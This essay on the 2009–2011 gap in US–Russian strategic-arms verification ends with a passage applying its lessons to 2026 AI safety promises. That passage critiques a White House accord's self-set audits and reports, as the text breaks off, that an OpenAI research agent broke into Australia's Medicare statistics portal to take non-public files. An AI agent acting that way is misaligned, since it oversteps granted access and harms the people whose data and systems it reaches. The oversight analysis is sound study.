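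The parties could also have extended START I and amended the parts they disliked. The former Soviet republics of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan no longer had nuclear weapons, but each was a party to the treaty and had to agree to any extension. Even a two-year extension would have been an amendment, because Article XVII allowed only five-year extensions, and all five countries' legislatures would have had to approve it. The Arms Control Association's *START Decision Put Off to 2009* quotes a State Department official who said the Bush administration had concluded it would be difficult to "cherry-pick" parts of the treaty and get the other parties to agree. The official added that Russia preferred to deal with the United States alone. Russia and the United States would also have wanted to remove different things, since Russia wanted to loosen the rules on telemetry and mobile missiles that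 many American officials valued most.

Voluntary transparency would have avoided these problems. Each side could have notified the other of changes and invited visitors to its bases without following START I's long procedures. Supporters argued that the United States now needed to know only the general trends in Russia's forces, and that rigid inspection rules could themselves cause friction. But a host government that chooses when and where visitors may come can keep them away from anything that would embarrass it. Either government could also have stopped cooperating without breaking any obligation.

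Several analysts and members of Congress wanted to keep START I's measures in force until the Moscow Treaty ended in 2012, which would have closed the gap between the two treaties' expiry dates. Ellen Tauscher, who chaired a House subcommittee on strategic forces, circulated a letter in July 2007 arguing that START I's transparency had built confidence on both sides. But the parties would also have had to keep START I's definitions and database, and its inspections would still have been a weak check on the Moscow Treaty's warhead limit.

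A new treaty could have matched its inspections to its limits. Russia wanted one that reduced each side to 1,500 warheads, limited delivery vehicles and counted warheads much as START I had. That would have restricted how many stored warheads the United States could put back on its missiles. American critics replied that Russia's old missiles were already going out of service, so the United States would be giving up flexibility in return for reductions that would happen without a treaty. A new treaty would also take time to negotiate. In the Arms Control Association's panel transcript *START Follow-On Treaty* (2009), Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator of START I, recalled that talks on that treaty had begun nine years before it was signed.

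### Talks under the Bush administration

In a speech to Russian diplomats in June 2006, Putin proposed negotiating a replacement for START I. Joseph and Kislyak discussed the subject at the opening of their security dialogue in September and again in December, though it was not high on their agenda. Russia asked for a treaty "similar in size and complexity to START" and a regular working group to draft it. An American official said Washington had "no appetite for those big, giant documents". Joseph at first rejected the working group, but lower-ranking officials later held a series of meetings on monitoring.

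At this stage the two sides already agreed that some of START I's monitoring should continue. The United States offered voluntary notifications and site visits, but Russia wanted the measures in a binding treaty that also limited warheads. One Russian official said that Russian law required such measures to be part of a legally binding agreement. The Congressional Research Service explains that Russia needed a binding treaty before it could give foreigners access to sensitive military and nuclear sites. Russia could therefore admit an American inspector to a missile base in November 2009, while START I was in force, but could not have done so two months later under a joint declaration.

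The legal argument helped Russia's bargaining position, but it did not support all of Russia's demands. As the official described it, Russian law required a binding agreement on access, but did not require that agreement to limit warheads or missiles. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the two sides could try to meet the requirement with a separate executive agreement or memorandum of understanding on visits. Limits on American forces were a political demand that Russia would probably have made whatever its law said.

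The American position shifted slowly. In July 2007 Condoleezza Rice, who had succeeded Powell as secretary of state, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said they had discussed a "post-START arrangement", without deciding its form. Rice and Robert Gates, who had replaced Rumsfeld as secretary of defense, went to Moscow that October. Gates said afterwards that the United States might accept "a binding agreement" preserving some of START I if it was "narrowly focused". This partly met the legal objection, but the United States still refused to limit the number of weapons. When they returned to Moscow in March 2008, Rice said that relations with Russia no longer required the kind of "highly articulated, expensive limitations and verification procedures" that the United States had negotiated with the Soviet Union. At Sochi in April, Bush and Putin promised further reductions but did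 not settle how to record or check them.

Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 interrupted the talks, though accounts differ on how badly. Pikayev writes that they were frozen for several months, while the Congressional Research Service reports that both sides agreed to continue in September and October. The United States made its most detailed proposal in October, so any complete halt was probably short.

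That proposal was a short, binding treaty with a longer, non-binding appendix on transparency. According to the Arms Control Association, it would have replaced both START I and the Moscow Treaty and kept the latter's limit of 1,700 to 2,200 operationally deployed warheads beyond 2012. The appendix provided for occasional visits to some sites but left out the more intrusive inspections, including the permanent monitoring of the missile plant at Votkinsk. One participant told the Congressional Research Service that the United States was willing to give up the monitoring at Votkinsk because the Moscow Treaty did not count delivery vehicles. American officials also no longer planned to calculate Russia's deployed warheads, since each side would simply declare its total. Even with the visits, the United States would have had no dependable way to check Russia's declaration.

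Russia rejected the draft. In a speech on 10 October, Dmitry Medvedev, who had succeeded Putin as president that year, said that "what we need is a treaty and not a declaration", a reference to the form of the Moscow Treaty. Lavrov met Rice in Egypt on 8 November and afterwards said it was an "absolute necessity" to limit "the total number of carriers". Russia also wanted to count missiles with conventional warheads, because the United States could later fit them with nuclear ones. The United States had dealt with the objection about Russian law by accepting a binding text, but it had not dealt with Russia's concern about the missiles and bombers that could carry American reserve warheads.

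START I required its parties to meet by 5 December 2008 to consider an extension. Officials from all five countries did so in Geneva on 17 November, during a session of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. They took no action, so the meeting satisfied the requirement but did nothing to preserve the treaty's inspections. The American mission announced that the parties "will continue to consider the issue", and a State Department official said the outcome left every option open for President-elect Barack Obama. American and Russian officials discussed the draft treaty at length on 15 December, in the Bush administration's last round of talks, but settled none of the outstanding issues.

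### Eight months for a new treaty

During his campaign, Obama wrote that he would seek Russia's agreement to extend "essential monitoring and verification provisions" before START I expired. Once in office, he chose to replace the treaty instead. Hillary Clinton, his secretary of state, agreed with Lavrov in Geneva on 6 March 2009 to aim for a new agreement by the end of the year. In early April, Obama and Medvedev met in London and told their negotiators to begin at once. They wanted a binding treaty that allowed fewer warheads than the Moscow Treaty and included "effective verification measures drawn from the experience" of START I.

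This ended the long argument about whether to have a treaty but left very little time to write one. The Senate confirmed Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, on 3 April, and she met her Russian counterpart, Anatoly Antonov, in Rome on 24 April, the Arms Control Association reported. According to the Congressional Research Service, the talks started slowly, partly because both governments had to rebuild teams of specialists after years of treating arms control as a low priority. NTI reported that Gottemoeller warned early on that the negotiators could not rush to finish if the talks were going badly.

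The time needed for ratification made the schedule even less realistic. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Lugar on START Verification* points out that the Senate had taken more than nine months to approve even the short Moscow Treaty. At that pace, Obama and Medvedev would have had to sign the new treaty by late February 2009, before negotiations had even begun, to bring it into force before START I expired. Unless the Senate acted much faster, there would be a gap in inspections even if the negotiators met every deadline.

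The presidents narrowed some of the differences at a summit in Moscow in July. They agreed on a range of 1,500 to 1,675 warheads, but their range for delivery vehicles ran from the Russian proposal of 500 to the American proposal of 1,100. Verification remained difficult because Russia still wanted to end the monitoring at Votkinsk, relax the restrictions on mobile missiles and stop sharing telemetry. A temporary arrangement would have to either address or omit these subjects.

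### The bridging agreement

As late as October, American officials indicated that they had not decided what to do if START I expired before the new treaty was complete. Brooks told a meeting that month that he could think of four or five legitimate ways in international law to cover the gap, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Update* (2009). An executive agreement could have continued some of START I's inspections for a few months. The two governments could also have signed the new treaty and applied its verification measures provisionally, before their legislatures approved it.

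By mid-November both governments said they were working on a "bridging agreement", but they gave conflicting accounts of its content. Michael McFaul, Obama's adviser on Russia, told reporters that it "hasn't been negotiated yet", then agreed with a journalist's suggestion that it would continue START I. An official at the Russian foreign ministry also spoke of extending START I, but the ministry later clarified that Russia would be ready to apply the new treaty provisionally. Podvig (2009), in *START bridging agreement*, thought provisional application was probably the best option, since Russia had many reasons not to extend the old treaty.

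Provisional application would have covered a delay in ratification but not a delay in the negotiations, because the parties could not apply a treaty they had not finished writing. Continuing part of START I would have covered both, but Russia would have had to accept inspections under rules it was trying to change. Neither government published a draft of the bridging agreement or said which of these approaches the negotiators finally pursued.

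On 20 October, alongside the talks in Geneva, the two sides signed a document on closing the American monitoring post at Votkinsk, one of START I's measures. Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009), a leaked American cable, contains the text. It required the monitors to leave Russia by the day START I expired and covered packing materials, trucks, customs charges and the return of buildings that the Americans had named after Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had not signed, so Russia and the United States agreed to observe the document temporarily until those three states did.

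The Washington Times (2009) reported that Obama's officials told Congress they had been "stuck" with a deal on Votkinsk made under Bush. Paula DeSutter, who had overseen verification at Bush's State Department, replied that she had sent Russia only a proposal in November 2008, which the new administration could have changed. Russia had rejected the whole American draft, which supports her point that nothing bound her successors. But the Russians knew from the draft that Washington had once been willing to do without the monitors at Votkinsk.

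### Lugar's bill

Russian inspectors in the United States received diplomatic-style privileges and immunities under START I's inspection protocol, and these would lapse with the treaty. Reif (2009), in *Playing Chess With Russia*, explained that the inspectors would then have no legal authority to remain in the country. Even if Russia had agreed to continue inspections informally, the American government would have needed a new legal basis for receiving Russian teams.

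Lugar introduced a bill on 4 November 2009. The U.S. Senate's *START I Treaty Inspections and Monitoring Protocol Continuation Act of 2009* (2009) authorised the president to give the old privileges and immunities to Russian officials whom the United States invited after 5 December, but only for inspections or monitoring consistent with START I's procedures. The authority would end on 5 June 2010, or earlier if a new agreement replaced the protocol. The bill had support from both parties, including Kyl and Kerry, who disagreed about much else in arms control.

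The bill only gave the president permission to receive inspectors, although The Washington Times reported that it would have obliged the White House to negotiate the continuation of certain measures. Lugar stressed that the president need not admit any inspectors unless Russia did the same. Reif called the bill "more or less a half measure" because Russia might not reciprocate. The criticism was fair, since Congress could not change Russian law or give American inspectors access to Russian bases. But the bill would have removed one obstacle in advance, with little downside.

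The Foreign Relations Committee approved the bill without changes, and it went onto the Senate's calendar on 20 November. ProPublica's record of the bill (2009) lists no major action after that date. The administration had said legislation was unnecessary because the executive branch would prepare a transition document.

### The joint statement of 4 December 2009

According to The Washington Times, negotiators worked intensively for weeks on a legally binding bridging mechanism but failed to complete it before START I expired. A Republican Senate aide said they had started too late. Kimball thought the White House had not had enough time and blamed the Bush administration for leaving it without a head start. Republicans answered that the two administrations wanted such different treaties that earlier negotiations would not have been prudent. This is a reasonable defence for not having a complete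 treaty by January 2009, but a much weaker one for not having arranged to continue the monitoring. Both administrations had wanted some of it to continue, and a modest agreement on inspections could have left open how many missiles each side could keep.

Russia may also have been less anxious than the United States about a few months without inspections. Pikayev reports that some Russian analysts privately saw an advantage in less transparency. They argued that American forces were stronger and that accurate information about Russia's missiles would help the United States target them. This was evidently not the Russian government's whole view, since it had spent three years asking for a binding treaty.

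On 4 December Obama and Medvedev issued a joint statement instead of an agreement. They committed in principle to keep cooperating "in the spirit of the START Treaty" after it expired, and stated their "firm intention" that a new treaty should enter into force "at the earliest possible date".

The statement did not name any START I measure that would continue. A government could have stopped sending data, refused an inspection or encrypted its telemetry the next day without breaking a specific promise. American officials confirmed that START I would no longer be legally binding. Pikayev read the wording as a decision to make no specific commitments, legal or political. Like the Joint Declaration of 2002, the presidents' statement described a cooperative relationship but did not require either side to supply information.

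The Congressional Research Service reported that most observers expected the two countries to continue at least some of START I's monitoring while they finished the new treaty. Brooks told the Arms Control Association panel on 9 December that missing the deadline was "a fact, but it's not a problem", and he expected the gap to last "weeks, not months, not years". The presidents met in Copenhagen on 18 December, but the treaty was not ready to sign. Collina reported in *START Stalls; Talks Continue* that the main unresolved issues concerned verification, especially telemetry.

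Gottemoeller (2010) described the result almost a year later in *Let's Get Back to Work with Russia*, which urged the Senate to approve New START. The last American inspector had to leave Russia by midnight on 4 December 2009, she wrote, and since then the United States had received no data exchanges on Russia's strategic forces and inspected none of their bases. She did not explain why the bridging talks had failed.

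## Judging compliance without inspections, 2009–2011

From 5 December 2009 to 5 February 2011, the Moscow Treaty was in force without START I. Negotiators had failed to complete a bridging agreement, so neither country had any right to inspect the other's strategic forces or receive data about them. The Christian Science Monitor's *DOES resume monitoring of both sides nuclear forces* quotes Joshua Pollack, a consultant to the US government on nuclear issues, as writing that neither arsenal had been subject to "any binding limits" since START I expired. He did not mention the Moscow Treaty, but he was right in practice, because its limit did not apply until 31 December 2012. American analysts could only estimate whether Russia was on course to meet that limit, with less information than before.

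### What stopped and what continued

According to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009), the American monitors left the missile plant at Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, the day before START I expired. Up to 30 Americans had worked there at a time. Kyl's *NSWG Travel* (2009), a Senate speech given two weeks earlier, included a press article about their routine. They watched the gate around the clock, stopped traffic with red lights, and could inspect the cargo of any truck or railcar long enough to carry a missile. They could also record the serial numbers of missiles limited by START I, which helped analysts track them after deployment. Twice a day they checked the perimeter to make sure no missile could leave another way.

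A former inspector called the work monotonous, because months could pass without a missile to inspect. A retired nuclear weapons officer doubted its value, since a government with something to hide could build it elsewhere. But the months without missiles confirmed that Russia was building few. The production rate also limits how many missiles the United States could have missed after the monitors left. The Arms Control Association used a rate of about seven SS-27 missiles a year, while another article in Kyl's speech said Russia planned 30 new missiles a year. Over fourteen months, that comes to 8 to 35 missiles, or 32 to 140 warheads if each missile carried four.

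The table shows what happened to each of the main sources of information.

| Source | Under START I | During the gap | Under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on missiles, launchers and bombers | Every six months, last for July 2009 | None | Every six months, first for 5 February 2011 |
| Notices of movements and other changes | Required | Not required | Required |
| Inspections of bases | Allowed | None | Allowed from 6 April 2011 |
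| Monitoring at Votkinsk | Permanent | None | 48 hours' notice before a new missile leaves the plant |
| Missile test measurements | Required, with few exceptions | Not required | Exchanged only if both sides agree |
| Satellites | In use, with a ban on interference | In use, without that ban | In use, with a ban on interference |

The United States went without information for longer than fourteen months. The last START I data were for July 2009 and the first New START data were for February 2011, nineteen months later. New START allowed inspections from its sixtieth day. According to the State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011), the first American team arrived in Russia on 13 April 2011, more than sixteen months after the monitors left Votkinsk. The team finished inspecting a base for SS-19 missiles three days later. Air & Space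 Forces Magazine's *Off to a Good New START* quotes James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, as telling Congress that the visit "went about as expected".

The United States had gotten most of its information on Russian forces from satellites even under START I, and it continued to use them. But START I had also let each side occasionally require the other to display bombers or mobile launchers in the open for six hours so that satellites could count them. That right lapsed in December 2009, and the Moscow Treaty had nothing similar.

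A few other agreements remained in force. The 1987 INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections had ended in 2001, but the United States and Russia still had to exchange notifications, according to the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2011). A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice before launching an ICBM or submarine missile. The Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights over Russia, though the department listed problems with access to Kaliningrad and with restricted airspace. None of these agreements required Russia to disclose how many warheads its missiles carried.

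Obama and Medvedev had promised to keep cooperating "in the spirit of the START Treaty", but there is little public evidence that this led to voluntary notifications about strategic forces. The Arms Control Association's *365 Days, Zero Inspections* excerpts a 2 December 2010 article in which five former secretaries of state wrote that Russia "has not been required to provide notifications" since START I expired. Their wording leaves open whether Russia sent any voluntarily.

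### The RS-24

In his November 2009 speech, Kyl asked how the United States would monitor the RS-24, Russia's new mobile missile with several warheads, once the monitors had left Votkinsk. He cited public reports that the missile would make up 80 per cent of Russia's ICBM force by 2016.

Russia first deployed the missile during the gap. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2011), three went to Teykovo, a base north-east of Moscow, in early 2010, and three more followed in December. The regiment of six began regular duty in March 2011, after a period of "experimental combat service". Outsiders learned of the deployment slowly. Press reports of it appeared in April 2010, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010) recorded that Vladimir Popovkin, a first deputy defence minister, confirmed it in July at the Farnborough air show in England. Under START I, Russia would have had to notify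 the United States directly.

Under START I, Russia could have deployed the RS-24 with several warheads only if it was a new type of missile, not a version of the single-warhead SS-27, which Russia calls Topol-M.

Most of the evidence suggests that the RS-24 was a version of the older Topol-M. TASS reports that the chief designer, Yuri Solomonov, described it in June 2008 as an enhanced development of the Topol-M with multiple warheads. The Federation of American Scientists considers it essentially the same missile with a modified section for carrying warheads. The launchers were so alike that Russia was to mark its RS-24 test launcher "with paint or in a similar manner" so that inspectors could identify it, according to a START I commission document quoted on the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces website. Russian officials maintained that the missile was a new system. The United States could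 have disputed this in the START I commission while that treaty was in force. By 2010 START I had expired, and the Moscow Treaty let each side choose its own missiles, so the deployment was lawful.

Russia may have waited for START I to expire before deploying the RS-24. Its missile forces had planned to deploy the missile in 2009 and deployed it within months of the treaty's end. But new missiles can also be late for technical or economic reasons, as Pikayev pointed out, and no public evidence settles the question.

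Outside analysts also disagreed about how many warheads the missile carried. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces counted three, though press reports mentioned four. It expected to have the correct number only once New START was ratified. The Arms Control Association estimated four or more, and one of the articles in Kyl's speech gave a maximum of ten, which the Federation of American Scientists rejected. Six missiles could therefore have carried 18 to 60 warheads, and even 60 would have been less than 3 per cent of the Moscow Treaty's ceiling. The uncertainty mattered more for forecasts, because the Arms Control Association expected Russia to deploy about 85 of the missiles eventually, which would mean 340 warheads at four each but 850 at ten.

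The American government probably knew more than these analysts did. Russia carried out the missile's second and third flight tests in December 2007 and November 2008, when START I still required it to share the measurements. American specialists should have been able to use these to work out how many reentry vehicles the missile released. But in 2010 they did not receive official notice of each deployment and could not examine the missile. Russia exhibited the RS-24 and its launcher under New START in March 2011. This was the first time American inspectors could examine the missile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview*.

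### What officials and critics claimed

Most public statements about the knowledge the United States lost without inspections come from the debate over New START, which Obama sent to the Senate in May 2010 and the Senate approved that December. Supporters had reason to stress how large the loss was, and critics had reason to stress how poorly the new treaty would replace the inspections.

Kyl spoke before New START existed. He warned that when START I expired on 5 December, the United States would "lose a significant source of information" that had supported its confidence in understanding Russian forces, and that Russia would lose information about American forces too. He was alarmed that nobody seemed to know what would follow, and said the lack of planning "borders on malpractice". He was criticising the administration, but he described the coming loss accurately. A year later he was the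 most prominent of the senators holding up New START. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Delay* connects the delay with the senators' demands for more money for the nuclear weapons complex, for which the administration had already offered an extra $625 million. Kyl may have thought the new inspections too weak to be worth hurrying for, but he was evidently prepared to let the gap in inspections continue while he bargained over other things.

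General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, was the witness supporters quoted most. Chilton (2010), in *Statement of General Kevin P. Chilton*, told senators on 20 July that without New START "we would rapidly lose some of our insight" into Russian forces. He said the military would then have to plan for the worst case, at greater cost, and use scarce intelligence resources on Russia. In other testimony, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee quotes in its October 2010 report on New START, he went further, saying that without the treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing". But in the same answer he said that the United States would have to estimate Russia's forces by satellite and other technical means, so he cannot have meant that it would know nothing, and his July statement is more accurate.

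Chilton was also describing a future without New START. By July, inspections had been suspended for more than seven months, yet he gave no example of anything the United States had failed to learn in that time. In December the former secretaries of state went further, writing that America's understanding of Russia's arsenal was being "degraded" each day and that the government had diverted resources from other security tasks to fill the gaps. One of them was Powell, who had told senators in 2002 that the expiry of START I's verification was not a pressing question. The passage that the Arms Control Association reprinted gives no figures for the loss in confidence or the cost of the extra intelligence work. In the Senate debate of 15 December (Congressional Record, 2010), a supporter of the treaty called it "a fact" that the United States would know less about the number, location and status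 of Russian warheads without New START. This was a sound inference from the end of inspections, but the speaker supported it by quoting Chilton.

Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, and Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, were asked mainly about New START's own verification. Gates testified that it provided "a firm basis for monitoring Russia's compliance". Mullen thought that, on balance, it would help the United States understand the Russian arsenal better than it had during the START I period. Neither statement assessed Russian warheads in 2010. In a letter to the committee about possible Russian cheating, Gates wrote that warheads above New START's limits would have "little or no effect" on the American ability to retaliate, because submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia had. If so, a few hundred extra Russian warheads during the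 gap would not have changed the military balance much. His letter suggests that the United States could tolerate the loss of information for a time, even though it could not judge compliance as well as before.

The committee supported ratification, so its concessions are more persuasive than its praise for the treaty. It wrote that under New START, as under START I, it would "still be difficult to determine with certainty" how many deployed warheads Russia had. Gates had told senators in 1992, as director of central intelligence, that the intelligence agencies would have difficulty counting Russian warheads. In December 2009, then, the United States lost regular checks on information that was already incomplete.

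The committee also explained that although inspectors could visit only a few missiles, each visit that found no excess warheads made widespread cheating less likely, and that a large violation was easier to find than a small one. Suppose that Russia had put extra warheads on 100 of the 465 ICBMs it declared in July 2009, and that inspectors chose ten missiles at random in a year, the most that New START allows. They would have had about a 91 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 100. If Russia had altered only 20 missiles, the chance would have been about 36 per cent. There were no inspections in 2010, so inspectors could not have found either violation that year.

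Critics of New START accepted that inspections were valuable but argued that the new ones fell short. *New START: Potemkin Village Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, found the treaty's verification measures less rigorous than START I's (New START Working Group, 2010). This especially worried the group because verification has to become more reliable as arsenals shrink. Two hundred hidden warheads would have equalled about 3 per cent of START I's ceiling of 6,000 but 13 per cent of New START's 1,550. This was an argument for stronger inspections than New START's, but the alternative before the Senate was to have no inspections. The committee noted that neither government had proposed extending START I.

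### The State Department's compliance reports

In July 2010, while the Senate was considering New START, the State Department published its first report in five years on whether other countries were keeping their arms control agreements. Collina and Crail (2010) reported in *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* that the department found Russia "in compliance with" START I's central limits throughout the treaty's fifteen-year term. Several disputes that each side had raised in the treaty's commission were still unresolved when the treaty expired.

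Senator John McCain called these disputes, and doubts about Russia's chemical and biological weapons, "a matter of significant concern". The day before, Gottemoeller had told the Associated Press that the unresolved START I issues were minor and technical, that the most serious ones had been settled, and that neither side had accused the other of violating the treaty. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that the two governments had agreed to keep the remaining disputes confidential, so outsiders could not check her description of them. Russia published its own list of complaints on 7 August. It objected that the United States had turned five ICBM silos in California into launchers for missile defence interceptors, and said it could not rule out that converted B-1 bombers could return to nuclear missions.

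One earlier dispute was about warheads. According to The Washington Times (2010), the department said in its previous report, in 2005, that the United States could not determine whether Russia had exceeded START I's warhead limits. Collina and Crail write that the same report found Russia in compliance with the central limits. Both accounts could be right if the difficulty concerned individual missiles. Russian crews covered reentry vehicles during inspections, and some of the covers made it hard for Americans to count them. Even if inspectors could not confirm that a particular missile held ten reentry vehicles or fewer, they could still be confident that Russia's total was below 6,000.

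The 2010 finding was easy to reach because Russia's last START I total was 3,897 warheads, more than 2,000 below that treaty's ceiling. It did not show whether Russia was on course to meet the Moscow Treaty's much lower limit, which used a different and undefined count. The Arms Control Association (2010) presented the finding as a reason to expect that Russia would comply with New START. It was reasonable evidence of Russia's general conduct, but Russia built that record while inspectors were visiting its bases.

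The department's next report, in August 2011, covered 2009 and 2010, which included all but five weeks of the gap. Its part on treaties with Russia and other successors of the Soviet Union lists only the INF Treaty, although the Moscow Treaty was in force throughout both years. The department had little to assess under the Moscow Treaty, since the limit was not yet due.

### The first New START figures

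New START took effect on 5 February 2011, and both countries had to declare their forces as of that day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* gives the totals.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 882 | 521 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 1,124 | 865 |

In *It's Official*, Collina (2011) pointed out that Russia was already below New START's limits of 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, seven years before it had to be. The figures showed no sign that Russia had used the gap to build up its forces. They were also close to what outsiders had believed. After nineteen months without official data, Kristensen's estimate of the warheads on Russian missiles was off by about 8 per cent. This is the best public evidence that knowledge of the Russian arsenal had not deteriorated much,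 at least for a force that was shrinking as expected. It would be less reassuring if a government were trying to surprise the other side.

The declaration is limited evidence about the gap, because Russia made it before American inspectors returned and it described only one day. In principle, Russia could have added warheads in the summer of 2010 and removed them before February. That would not have broken any treaty then in force, but it would have taken considerable trouble for no lasting advantage.

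The figure of 1,537 is well below the Moscow Treaty's limit of 2,200, but it doesn't by itself show that Russia complied, because New START counts each bomber as one warhead, whatever it can carry. Gottemoeller told senators in June 2010 that the negotiators had chosen one instead of zero because the bombers, though they normally carried no nuclear weapons, still had a nuclear mission. The American definition under the Moscow Treaty included the weapons stored at bomber bases.

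The result also depends on how many bombers Russia had. Its published New START total of 521 counts missiles and bombers together. The last START I data listed 76 bombers, and in 2011 Kristensen subtracted the same number from the warhead total to get 1,461 warheads on missiles.

| Weapons counted per bomber | Calculation | Russian total | Compared with 2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, since none were aboard | 1,461 + 0 | 1,461 | 739 below |
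| One, as under New START | 1,461 + 76 | 1,537 | 663 below |
| Eight, as under START I | 1,461 + 608 | 2,069 | 131 below |
| Sixteen, the most cruise missiles each could carry | 1,461 + 1,216 | 2,677 | 477 above |

Small errors in the number of bombers would not change these conclusions. If Russia had *B* bombers and each counted as *k* weapons, its total would have been 1,537 + (*k* − 1) × *B*. Russia would have been within the limit with up to 94 bombers under START I's rule of eight weapons each, but over it with 45 or more under a rule that counted their full capacity of sixteen. The two rules therefore give opposite results for any number of bombers from 45 to 94.

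With 76 bombers, Russia would have reached the 2,200 limit at an average of about 9.7 weapons each. To apply the American definition, a verifier would have needed to know whether the bunkers at Russia's bomber bases held more than about 739 weapons, not counting spares. START I's inspectors could never establish this, and New START did not require Russia to declare it. The uncertainty had no legal consequence, because the Moscow Treaty ended on the day of the declaration. If the treaty had lasted until the end of 2012 and Russia's forces had stayed the same, the two governments could have defended opposite conclusions about whether Russia had complied.

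The American total of 1,800 is just as hard to translate into Moscow Treaty terms. Because New START left out the bombs and cruise missiles stored at bomber bases, the drop of 168 from the American count of 1,968 at the end of 2009 does not mean that the United States had removed 168 warheads. Russia had no way to check the earlier count, but after February 2011 it could at least inspect the missiles.

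Satellites could not have replaced this information, as the next set of figures shows. *Nuclear Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares the February figures with those for September 2011. In those seven months, Russia's deployed missiles and bombers fell from 521 to 516, while its warheads rose from 1,537 to 1,566. An analyst who could count only missiles and bombers would have concluded that the force was shrinking.

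New START later lost its inspections too. The Senate required the president to report every January whether he could certify Russian compliance, according to the U.S. State Department's report for 2024. In January 2023 the department could not certify it because Russia was refusing inspections, though it did not accuse Russia of exceeding the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. Russia suspended its participation the next month but promised to respect the limits. By January 2025 the department could no longer determine that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024, and thought it might have gone slightly over for part of the year. The department could describe its doubt as a small excess because New START, unlike the Moscow Treaty, defined what to count. New START's limits ceased to be legally binding when it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to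 observe them for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to restore inspections.

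## Checking AI agreements that have no verification of their own

A verifier who wanted to know whether Russia would keep to 2,200 warheads had to answer four questions: what the Moscow Treaty limited and who defined it, what evidence existed apart from Russia's own word, which agreement supplied that evidence and for how long, and who could settle doubts. In the autumn of 2026, governments and companies made several promises about AI, also without verification. The same four questions apply to these promises, although none of them contains a number as definite as 2,200.

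### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

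Most of the text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they do what their developers intend), and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
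- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The standard in the second and third layers is whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor would therefore check whether the company followed its own plan, without judging whether the plan was good enough. Suppose a company chose to monitor 1 per cent of the tasks its models carry out during training. If its software did so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control was operating as intended, even if a model had broken into a hospital's computers during an unmonitored task.

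The promise about hacking has a similar weakness. Some hacking is intended, because AI companies have their models attack computer systems in tests to find out how dangerous the models are. If "in unintended ways" applies to hacking as well as to access, the company also decides which break-ins breach the accord. The Moscow Treaty likewise let each government decide which of its warheads to count.

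The accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore both report successful audits after very different examinations. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they settled on a common test, an outsider could at least compare the results.

The external auditor is still an advance on the Moscow Treaty, which provided for no outside checks. Business Standard notes that AI companies have mostly assessed the safety of their own products, and an outside evaluator may notice things that employees have missed or prefer not to report. But the findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers gives a government or the public a right to see them. An outsider could find out whether a company had named an auditor and a board committee, but would learn what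 the auditor had found only if the company chose to publish it.

No law provides any of this information, and the four layers have no dates. A company that still had no auditor at the end of 2026 could say it was still looking for one. The signatories wrote that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In June, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump had also ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most capable models before release. This could give officials their own evidence about a model, but only if its developer submitted the model.

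If someone doubts that a company is keeping its promises, the accord leaves the matter to the company's own board. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027, but the tasks that Crowell & Moring list do not include judging compliance with the accord. A company that falsely advertised an independent audit might face a case under American consumer law. The issue would be whether the company had deceived its customers, a narrower question than whether its controls were adequate.

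Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. The accord may well improve practices inside the companies, since an engineer who finds a fault can now point to a written commitment their chief executive signed. Outsiders have less reason for confidence, because they will see little of the result.

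### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

An outsider with no right to inspect depends on companies to report their own failures. A breach in June 2026, three months before the accord, gives some indication of how well they do this. OpenAI had asked an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, to research medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

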